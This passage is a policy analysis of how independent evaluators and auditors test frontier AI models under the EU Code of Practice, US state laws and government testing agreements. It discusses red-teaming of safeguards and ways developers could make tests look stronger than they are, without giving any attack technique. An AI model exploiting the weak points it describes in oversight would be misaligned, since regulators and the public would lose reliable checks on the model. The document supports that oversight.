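- enough time to design, run and analyse the tests
- enough computing power, staff and engineering support, including for repeat runs

The drafters give at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate testing time for most systemic risks and methods. SecureBio had only four days with OpenAI's Astra. A developer could argue that a particular test needs less time, because the 20 days are an example and not a fixed minimum. It would have a harder time justifying a short test by citing its launch date. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which is more demanding than the "as appropriate" in many developers' own frameworks.

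### The duty to use outside evaluators

The main duty, in Appendix 3.5, requires a developer to have independent external evaluators assess a model before release, in addition to running its own evaluations. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and good information security. If they need commercially confidential information, they must agree to protect it. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, for help meeting the duty.

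The developer must not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs from test runs without the evaluators' express permission. This rule is especially useful for red-teaming because a developer who could watch the attacks might block those exact phrasings before the test ended, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they were.

The rule also creates a practical difficulty, because account monitoring stores and analyses what users type. Testers who want to know whether the developer would catch a criminal have to let the developer monitor them. They could allow monitoring for that part of the test and refuse it for the rest.

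The drafters don't state clearly whether outsiders must test safeguards. Outsiders must run evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which includes the standard on adversarial pressure. But a developer could argue that this standard applies to its evaluations taken together. It might ask outsiders to measure what a helpful-only model knows about biology, have its own staff attack the filters, and claim to have covered everything. In the measure on model evaluations, the drafters list red-teaming only as one example method, alongside question sets and benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) likewise summarizes the duty as outsiders assessing models for systemic risk, without separately mentioning safeguards.

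The broader reading is more convincing where a release depends on safeguards. The drafters ask readers to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. If outsiders confirm that a model could help someone build a weapon, but only the developer's staff test the filters meant to prevent this, then no outsider has checked the protection that the public relies on. Still, a developer could reasonably defend the narrow reading, and the AI Office would need to settle the point.

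### The two exemptions

A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer applies this test to each risk separately, so a model could be exempt for manipulation but not for hacking. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also either predate the chapter or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment.

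The developer then compares the two models. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The developer must also know of no difference between the models or their safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

This exemption saves developers from repeating expensive tests on a model that has hardly changed, but it has two weaknesses. First, an independent evaluator may never have tested a reference model from before July 2025. Second, once a developer has completed its own assessment of an exempt model, that model can serve as the reference for the next, so a series of small changes could pass without outside testing.

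Safeguards make the comparison less reliable. Benchmarks mostly measure capability, and a developer may not know that a small change to a filter has created a new way to bypass it. Attacking the changed filter is the obvious way to find out, but the exemption removes the duty to have outsiders do this.

The other exemption applies when a developer cannot find a qualified outside evaluator to appoint. The developer must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It can then proceed without an outside evaluation, but must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

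Without this exemption, a shortage of evaluators could block a release. But evaluators might also turn down an offer because the fee is too low or the confidentiality terms are too strict. The drafters do not explicitly require the developer to offer reasonable terms, but it must justify its use of either exemption in its Model Report, the account of a model's risks that it must send to the AI Office. An official can question a search that looks designed to fail, though usually only when the developer is about to release the model.

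If the search succeeds, the developer appoints the evaluator. It must explain its choice to the AI Office using the qualification criteria, but it does not need the Office's consent. A developer with several qualified candidates can pick the one it expects to be most lenient and cite that candidate's expertise as the reason. The Act separately allows the Commission to appoint its own experts to test a model.

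### Access after release, retaliation and reports

Measure 3.5 extends outside testing past the model's release. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market for a given risk, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies too. Researchers apply for this access, and the developer must publish its selection criteria. This is more open than a private invitation, but the developer still chooses the evaluators.

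These evaluators get a safe harbour. The developer must not take legal or technical action against them, such as suing them or closing their accounts, in retaliation for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, endanger public safety, misuse confidential user data or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing weaknesses. Under that procedure, the developer can delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

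These protections appear only in the measure on monitoring after release, so evaluators who test a model before release have to negotiate similar terms in their contracts. A developer can also punish a critic without legal or technical action, by not inviting them to test the next model.

Under Measure 7.4, the developer must include any available reports by outside evaluators in its Model Report, while respecting existing confidentiality obligations and leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. The developer must separately describe the access and resources it gave them, or have them send that information to the AI Office. It must also explain whether and how their input affected its decision to release the model.

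The AI Office could therefore learn much more about a test than it would from a typical system card. The public may learn much less, because developers publish only a summarised Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The confidentiality condition is another weakness, because a developer could write a contract that keeps the evaluator's full report from the AI Office.

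### From the third draft to guidance on evaluators

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs, independent experts whom the Commission appointed nine months before they finished their work. In March 2025 they published the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), with 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. The final version has 10, which does not necessarily mean weaker duties, because one commitment can cover several subjects. Outside evaluation has no commitment of its own in the final version, and its terms are spread over an appendix and several measures.

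By the third draft, the chairs had also dropped measurable targets and strengthened the commitments on reporting. The final duty on outside testing similarly requires a developer to tell the AI Office what it provided, but does not require it to hire three evaluators or give them 200 hours.

The industry favoured more discretion. A month after the chapter appeared, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommended such assessments "where appropriate", while the Code requires them unless an exemption applies. Some of the Code's final terms still meet the Forum's main concerns. A developer who cannot find a qualified tester can go ahead without one, and testers must have good security before they get access. Supporters of stricter independence can object that the developer runs the search and picks the tester in both cases.

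In June 2026, almost a year after the chapter appeared, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators. It provisionally scheduled the workshop for 15 July and asked for people with experience in evaluating models, including red-teaming, or a strong record in AI governance. The European Commission said it would use their opinions to develop "robust requirements" for evaluators whom developers engage, but gave no date for finishing them. The requirements could limit how much income an evaluator may receive from a developer, or specify whether a former employee of the developer may take part. Until the Office decides, developers and evaluators have to interpret the glossary themselves.

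### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations chaired by Conrad Stosz of the AI research nonprofit Transluce. NPR describes it as an industry group. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes one condition, that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". An evaluator can depend on a developer without being controlled by it. For example, a developer that supplies 80% of a small nonprofit's income might never give it an instruction. The nonprofit could argue that it meets AEF-1 if it discloses the funding, but it would probably fail the EU test.

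SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and assesses others without payment, and its public reports disclose which arrangement applied. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. It also asks for model versions without safety filters or safety training, and tells readers if its access was inadequate. Developers can mark confidential information for removal from its reports, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

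This approach relies heavily on disclosure. A reader who knows about a fee can discount the report, but may not know by how much. Disclosure also helps only if the evaluator discloses the right things, and Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 has too few questions. Its checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor while they evaluate the model, but not whether they left the developer last month or are discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman lists real cases that he thinks the checklist missed.

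Bak-Coleman also objects that the condition on control does not bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, although evaluators must disclose a competitor's shareholding. The EU definition has a similar gap. The standard also cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which a careful evaluator could take to cover recent jobs. Bak-Coleman objects that a careless or self-interested evaluator could complete the checklist truthfully without mentioning those jobs.

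*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questions whether the Forum's members are independent themselves, since many share board members, former employers or donors with the AI industry. These ties are a good reason to want fuller disclosure, but they do not show that any member changed a finding.

### The evaluators' open letter

On 18 September 2026, after the heads of several developers had endorsed embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions for credible embedded evaluation.

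The signatories are more specific about money than the EU drafters are. They say developers should not own or govern an evaluating organisation or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and the organisation should refuse any payment or reward that depends on its findings. These conditions refer to AI companies in general, so they also cover money and control from a rival developer. A flat fee for the evaluation is still acceptable.

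The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to publish their findings and evidence. Developers could ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators would get as much access as highly privileged employees, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other outsiders. Developers would also embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.

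The letter covers more than the Code does on retaliation. Its signatories want protection for evaluators who choose reasonable methods or reach unflattering conclusions, and they ask for funding that evaluators can trust to continue. Such funding would address the fear of losing the next contract, but the signatories do not say who would provide it. The letter has no legal force, and a developer can invite embedded evaluators on weaker terms.

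### Three invented testers

The definitions lead to different answers for testers who might all describe themselves as independent.

- **A paid contractor.** A security firm with annual revenue of €2 million accepts €200,000 to attack a developer's safeguards for five weeks. The fee does not depend on the result. The firm does no other work for AI companies, and it can publish its report once the developer has removed confidential details.
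- **An unpaid nonprofit.** A charity takes no money from the developer, which gives it free access to the model. Under the contract, the charity needs the developer's approval for anything it publishes.
- **A consultancy with other business at the developer.** A firm with annual revenue of €1 billion sells the developer €15 million of management advice a year. A separate department offers to test the safeguards for an ordinary fee and has its own conflict of interest policy.

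| Tester | EU Code | AEF-1 | September 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | Independent, unless any fee creates dependence | Acceptable if it discloses the fee | Acceptable |
| Unpaid nonprofit | No financial dependence, but doubtful on control | Doubtful on control of its report | Not acceptable |
| Consultancy | Unclear | Probably acceptable if it discloses the business | Not acceptable |

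The contractor's fee is 10% of its revenue. Losing that fee would hurt the firm but probably not endanger it, so the firm is independent on the looser reading of the Code. If the developer became a regular customer and supplied half the firm's income, the answer would change under the Code. It might not change under the letter, because all of the money would still come from evaluations.

The nonprofit looks like the most independent of the three, but its contract gives the developer the right to approve what it publishes. The nonprofit can still reach its own conclusions in private, so the developer may not control how it reaches them in the narrowest sense. But the Code's drafters also expect evaluators to control the publication of their findings. The developer's right of approval conflicts with that expectation, and directly with the letter's condition of full editorial control. If the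 developer gave up the right, the nonprofit would have a good claim to independence under all three standards.

The consultancy earns only 1.5% of its revenue from the advisory work, so it hardly depends on the developer financially. But €15 million is a large sum to risk over one critical report, and the partner who manages the account may have influence over the department that writes the report. Under the Code, much would depend on whether the conflict of interest policy separates the partner from that department. The consultancy would have to give up the advisory work before it could test the model under the letter.

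## The view that independent audits should be required and overseen by law

Because a developer can decline to sign the EU Code and ignore the evaluators' open letter, supporters of mandatory auditing conclude that definitions of independence need legal force. They want the law to make audits compulsory, define who may carry them out, and put a public body in charge of the auditors. Without that body, nobody other than the developer and the auditor would check whether the auditor met the definition.

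American states began to legislate along these lines in 2026, but none has enacted the whole scheme. Illinois required audits but did not appoint anyone to supervise the auditors, while California provided for supervision of auditors but did not require any developer to have an audit.

### The argument from accounting and product safety

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* compares AI assurance with older professions. Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored one of the Californian bills, so it is arguing for its own policy. It points out that before the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934, investors had no standard way to check American companies' claims about their finances. Shared accounting rules, professional licences and codes of conduct followed over several decades. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to inspect the auditors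 of public companies.

Enron was required to have an outside auditor, but this did not prevent its fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, approved its accounts while also selling it consulting services. Congress responded by regulating auditors more closely. Supporters of AI auditing want similar supervision of AI auditors in place before a comparable failure.

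Product safety testing offers a different model from financial auditing. People who buy a toaster rely on the mark of a testing organisation, Underwriters Laboratories, without knowing how it tests toasters. A financial auditor works mostly from records and internal controls, while a product tester examines the product itself. Red-teaming is closer to product testing, but the American legislators mostly followed the accounting model.

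Fathom acknowledges that neither comparison fits perfectly. A company's books for last year stay the same, and a toaster behaves much the same from day to day. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, and its developer keeps updating it. Fathom thinks the older professions' institutions, such as accreditation and independence rules, carry over well, but most of their methods do not.

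Brundage and colleagues also argue that developers have good reasons to keep many details of their security confidential, so publishing everything would not be a safe way to earn trust. An auditor can instead examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move fast enough.

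### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains the first legal duty of this kind in the United States. It passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

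The audit duty covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. The act deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a poorly supervised model, or a model that escapes human control.

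From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The act's definitions do not explain "financial interest". Owning shares clearly counts, and an ordinary audit fee cannot, because the act allows it. A large consulting contract is less clear. The invented consultancy that sells a developer €15 million of management advice would meet the requirement if the phrase means ownership, but might not if it includes other business.

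Under the act, no state body approves the auditor, and there is no waiting period for auditors who used to work for the developer. But the auditor must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how it manages those conflicts. It must also show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

Auditors have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. The developer can make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. These restrictions protect real secrets but make it harder for an auditor to check a detail later or defend a disputed finding. The act sets no minimum time for the audit and does not mention access to the model itself or to a helpful-only version.

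The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess internal controls and describe the methods used. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. The state agency and the attorney general also get a redacted copy, so an official who suspects that a developer has hidden an embarrassing finding would need some other legal power to see the full text.

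A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. The act's penalties apply to developers, so an auditor who approves a bad safety programme faces little risk under it.

### Whether the Illinois audit reaches the safeguards

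Under SB 315, a third party audits compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its protections, but the section does not require anyone to attack those protections.

If a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will red-team the biology filters before every major release, the auditor would look for the contract, the dates and the experts' report, and would record a deviation if the developer had skipped a release. That would make a voluntary promise much easier to enforce. But if the developer promises only to consider outside testing where useful, the auditor has almost nothing to check. Penalties for breaking a framework, such as those in California's SB 53, give developers a reason to choose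 the vaguer wording.

One argument for a more demanding reading is that the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. If a developer has claimed that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with weapons, an auditor who must check compliance with the whole section needs some evidence that this is true, which attacking the filters would provide.

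This reading is possible but strained. The auditor could rely on the developer's own test records, and the act excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The required contents of the report also concern compliance and internal controls, and "materials" is a more natural word for documents than for a model. Unless the attorney general or a court decides otherwise, a careful auditor could approve a developer whose safeguards a skilled attacker would defeat within hours.

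### California supervises auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to a California State Senate press release, SB 813 is a voluntary framework, and Newsom's expert panel on AI had recommended independent third-party evaluations the year before.

The signed text of California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a conflict of interest, a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. It has to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

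The Californian definition of independence closely resembles the EU Code's, but it leaves out financial dependence and covers only the operational and management kinds. An organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. It must also make sure that financial relationships do not affect its judgement. A fee therefore does not in itself destroy independence, a point the EU Code leaves open, but there is no limit on how much of an organisation's income can come from one developer.

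No company has to hire a designated organisation. A company that does may benefit in court, because an audit under a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm. Earlier digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version of the bill went much further. It would have created a legal presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model. Legislators removed this presumption, which was the main reason for a developer to volunteer and also a strong reason to look for an easy certificate.

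The legislators also changed what the audit examines. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version in which a covered audit could examine whether an AI system or model complied with state law, or assess it against an advanced safety standard. In the signed text, a covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed for legal compliance. A designated organisation must know how to assess a model's risks, but the audit defined in the law again mostly examines the company's procedures.

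AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. Members of the public can report misconduct. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they take part in its audit, but they may do so as soon as the audit ends. They must refuse work if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version would have barred them from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

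### New York, Congress and a vetoed bill

New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue and computing thresholds as Illinois to determine which companies it covers, and adds a condition that computing costs exceed $100 million. It does not require annual audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed for an audit requirement in both New York and California, but that neither final law included one.

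| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Nobody, but auditors must register | Nobody |
| Test of independence | No financial interest either way | No operational or management dependence | No tie likely to impair objectivity | None |
| Who picks the auditor | Developer | Company, if it wants one | Company, from the register | No audit |
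| Auditor's access | Materials reasonably necessary | Not stated | None in the official digest | No audit |
| What the state or public learns | Redacted report and summary | Auditor's methods and changes in funding | Auditor's registration details | No audit report |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Loss of designation | Removal from register, referral for enforcement | None for audits |

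California nearly required audits two years earlier. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Like the Illinois clause, it called for an audit of compliance and a published report with redactions. But SB 1047 would also have required a state agency to write binding rules for the auditors. The Illinois clause instead refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for AI safety.

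In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would go further than any state law. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would require large developers to be assessed every six months by verification organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. These organisations would verify that developers are mitigating catastrophic risks, which is closer to testing safeguards than to auditing paperwork, although an assessor might still rely on documents. Members introduced the bill in July 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues list it as not enacted. If it became law, it could replace much of the Illinois scheme, because SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state agency has designated, as long as the federal rules on audits and incident reports are at least substantially equivalent.

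### New York City's experience with hiring tools

New York City has required independent audits of some AI systems since 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have had it audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

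This law is more precise than SB 315 about what the auditor must do. The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people from each sex and racial or ethnic group, then divide each rate by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, covering less than 5% of the employers, and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. Employers without a posted report had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only where a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Each employer largely decides for itself whether its tool does, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without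 a report is ignoring the law or is not covered by it.

Illinois has mostly avoided this problem. Few companies exceed its thresholds for revenue and computing power, and those that do must file a disclosure statement with the state from 2027, so officials and journalists would notice if one of them published no audit report. The quality of the audits is a bigger worry, because the Illinois law lets the auditor decide what evidence is enough, whereas the hiring law specifies what to measure.

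### How much confidence an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so readers can tell a light audit from a thorough one. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to take on trust.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
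- **AAL-2** requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the developer's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. It is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** would take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the company's systems and processes more fully. They do not think it feasible yet.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the developer. This too is beyond current methods.

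A developer might say that the same filter protects every customer. At the lowest level, an auditor might attack the version it receives and assume that customers get the same one. With AAL-2 access, the auditor could compare deployment records and interview engineers. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the developer had installed a stronger filter just for the test.

SB 315 does not mention levels of assurance. Its auditors get confidential documents and examine internal controls, which partly resembles AAL-2. But an auditor who never tests the model would know less about its safeguards than a good outside evaluator working at AAL-1. The four levels measure confidence in a conclusion, so readers also need to know what the conclusion is about, because an auditor could be almost certain that a developer followed a weak plan.

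Kalkar and colleagues propose that a verification organisation's finding specify the version assessed, the permitted uses, the controls and anything the assessment left out. The finding would apply only within those limits, so a new version would need a fresh review. Brundage and colleagues similarly want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, which can happen within days. The annual audit in Illinois covers a company, which may release several models and change its filters many times between reports.

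Kalkar and colleagues also object that lawmakers have designed verification around the biggest developers and catastrophic risks. They propose that a system's use should determine whether it needs independent verification. A model might need it when screening job applicants but not when drafting emails. This approach would bring more everyday harms under review and require many more auditors. Connecticut has started a small pilot in which the state can select up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards.

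### Objections to compulsory audits

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) puts the state agency's costs for an earlier version of the register at $5 million to $10 million a year. That is a lot to spend on a register when no developer in California has to commission a frontier safety audit. Illinois divides its administrative costs among the large developers, which also pay their own auditors. Each of these developers has revenue of more than $500 million, so cost is a weak objection to SB 315, but it would be a serious one if legislators extended the duty to small companies.

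**Too few auditors.** MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. That is a short time to train people who understand both auditing and attacks on AI models. Fathom describes these skills as split between people who know how to gather evidence and stand behind a written opinion and people who know how AI systems fail. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia, and SB 315 accepts auditors who hire the technical experts they lack. An accounting firm could therefore lead an audit and bring in either red-teamers or a single safety expert to read the documents.

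Clients also have trouble recognising competent auditors. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that impressive online profiles do not show whether people have done this work. He would start with accreditation. California's designations could help, including for companies that need an auditor in Illinois.

According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature". Its representative argued that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of doubtful quality and create distrust. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and called the bill a good first step.

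The Chamber has a point, since an official register could make an incompetent auditor look respectable. Rumman Chowdhury told Fathom that she has to help define what "good" means in every evaluation she does. An auditor who negotiates the criteria with the client has much less to enforce than an accountant with published rules. But financial auditing developed many of its institutions after the law created a demand for them. Waiting for complete standards could take forever, especially if developers have no obligation that gives them a reason to want standards.

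Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. They want auditors to choose their own measures and adjust the scope when problems emerge. An Illinois auditor may already do this if the developer agrees. The legislature could require it with a short amendment saying that when a developer relies on a safeguard to prevent catastrophic harm, the auditor must attack that safeguard or commission someone who will. The obligation would stay clear even as the best methods of attack changed.

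Auditors who compete for developers' business may win clients by being lenient. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always suspect partiality when a company pays for its own assessment, so accreditors have to supervise the assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that inspects financial auditors. They also recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

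California will have some of these powers once its agency can suspend designations and remove auditors from the register. Illinois's SB 315 does not require auditors to hold a Californian designation or any other licence. An Illinois developer can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one after one year, and the act does not require it to explain the change.

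## The view that governments should test the models themselves

The simplest argument for having public bodies test advanced models themselves is that a government institute does not compete for developers' business. A developer therefore cannot respond to a critical report by hiring a more lenient competitor.

Government testers can also use classified information. Suppose an intelligence agency knows which step in making a nerve agent a terrorist group has been unable to complete. A tester who knows this can check whether a model helps with that step, while a private firm might spend its time on steps the group has already mastered. The agency could not safely give the firm the same information. A public body also answers to elected politicians, who can question its officials and change its budget, while a private evaluator answers to its owners, board or donors.

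Britain and the United States test models by agreement with the developers. The European Commission has the legal power to demand access to models, and has been able to enforce such demands since August 2026.

### The British agreements

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. According to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, its experts in attacking machine-learning systems look for weaknesses together with the developers. The work is meant to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help developers secure their systems. Because the institute advises developers as well as testing their systems, it may later have to judge defences that it helped to improve.

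The government has published the agreement that DSIT, the department responsible for the institute, signed with Google DeepMind. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company provides "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months. The memorandum does not define this phrase or specify whether access begins before release, whether it includes a helpful-only model or the weights, or how long a test may last. It also has no clause on who approves a report before publication. Because the memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", Google DeepMind could delay or refuse a test without breaking a contract.

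In practice, developers have done more than this text requires. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation.

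### The American agreements

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on unreleased advanced models.

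Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Their agreements with CAISI also support testing in classified environments, and experts from across the government can take part through a task force on AI and national security. This is good evidence that a public body can combine unusual access to models with secret knowledge, which few private testers could do.

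But CAISI also has to attack the protected version to learn whether the safeguards work, and NIST does not say how many of the 40 evaluations included such an attack. It also does not say whether a developer may refuse or postpone a test, or whether CAISI needs the developer's consent to publish. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, so developers apparently decide what to fix.

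### The Commission before it had enforcement powers

In spring 2026, the European Commission depended on AI companies to offer it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials about its Mythos model, but they had not yet discussed access. The British institute had already tested Mythos.

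Anthropic may not have refused access, since a Commission spokesperson would not tell reporters whether the Commission had asked for it. Anthropic may also have had reasonable security concerns, since the spokesperson could not yet name the EU bodies that would receive OpenAI's model or describe how they would protect it. Even so, the developers were deciding which governments could examine a model that worried all of those governments.

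### Article 92 of the AI Act

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

Article 92 contains the power to evaluate general-purpose models. The text in the European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for using it, after consulting the AI Board, in which the member states sit:

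- The Office wants to know whether a developer complies with the Act, and the information it has already requested is insufficient.
- The Office is investigating systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.

Under the first ground, an evaluation follows an unsatisfactory exchange of documents. The second ground is broader, because "in particular" implies that the Office can act without an alert. Before asking for access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. A request for access must give reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing.

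*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, sets out the access involved. The European Commission can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and can ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Its access may include everything the developer's employees can reach, and more. It can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not spoil a test, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did.

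The Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates if the case is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and the evidence appears to show an infringement. Neither the British memorandum nor NIST's announcement includes a comparable power.

Under the regulation, experts who test for the Commission must keep business secrets and other sensitive information confidential, and the rules on their work don't give them a right to publish. The developer would therefore lose its veto over what the public learns, but most of that control would pass to officials rather than to the experts.

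### Independence rules for the Commission's experts

The AI Office can evaluate a model with its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider:

- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer
- any contract between the expert and the developer under test, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months
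- any earlier appointment to carry out evaluations for the Commission

The second item covers rival developers, whom the EU Code's definition leaves out. The third is there because an expert can also come to depend on a public client. But the Commission only has to take these ties into account, so an expert who finished a €50,000 contract with a developer eight months ago could still qualify if officials decided the contract did not matter. Experts must also declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

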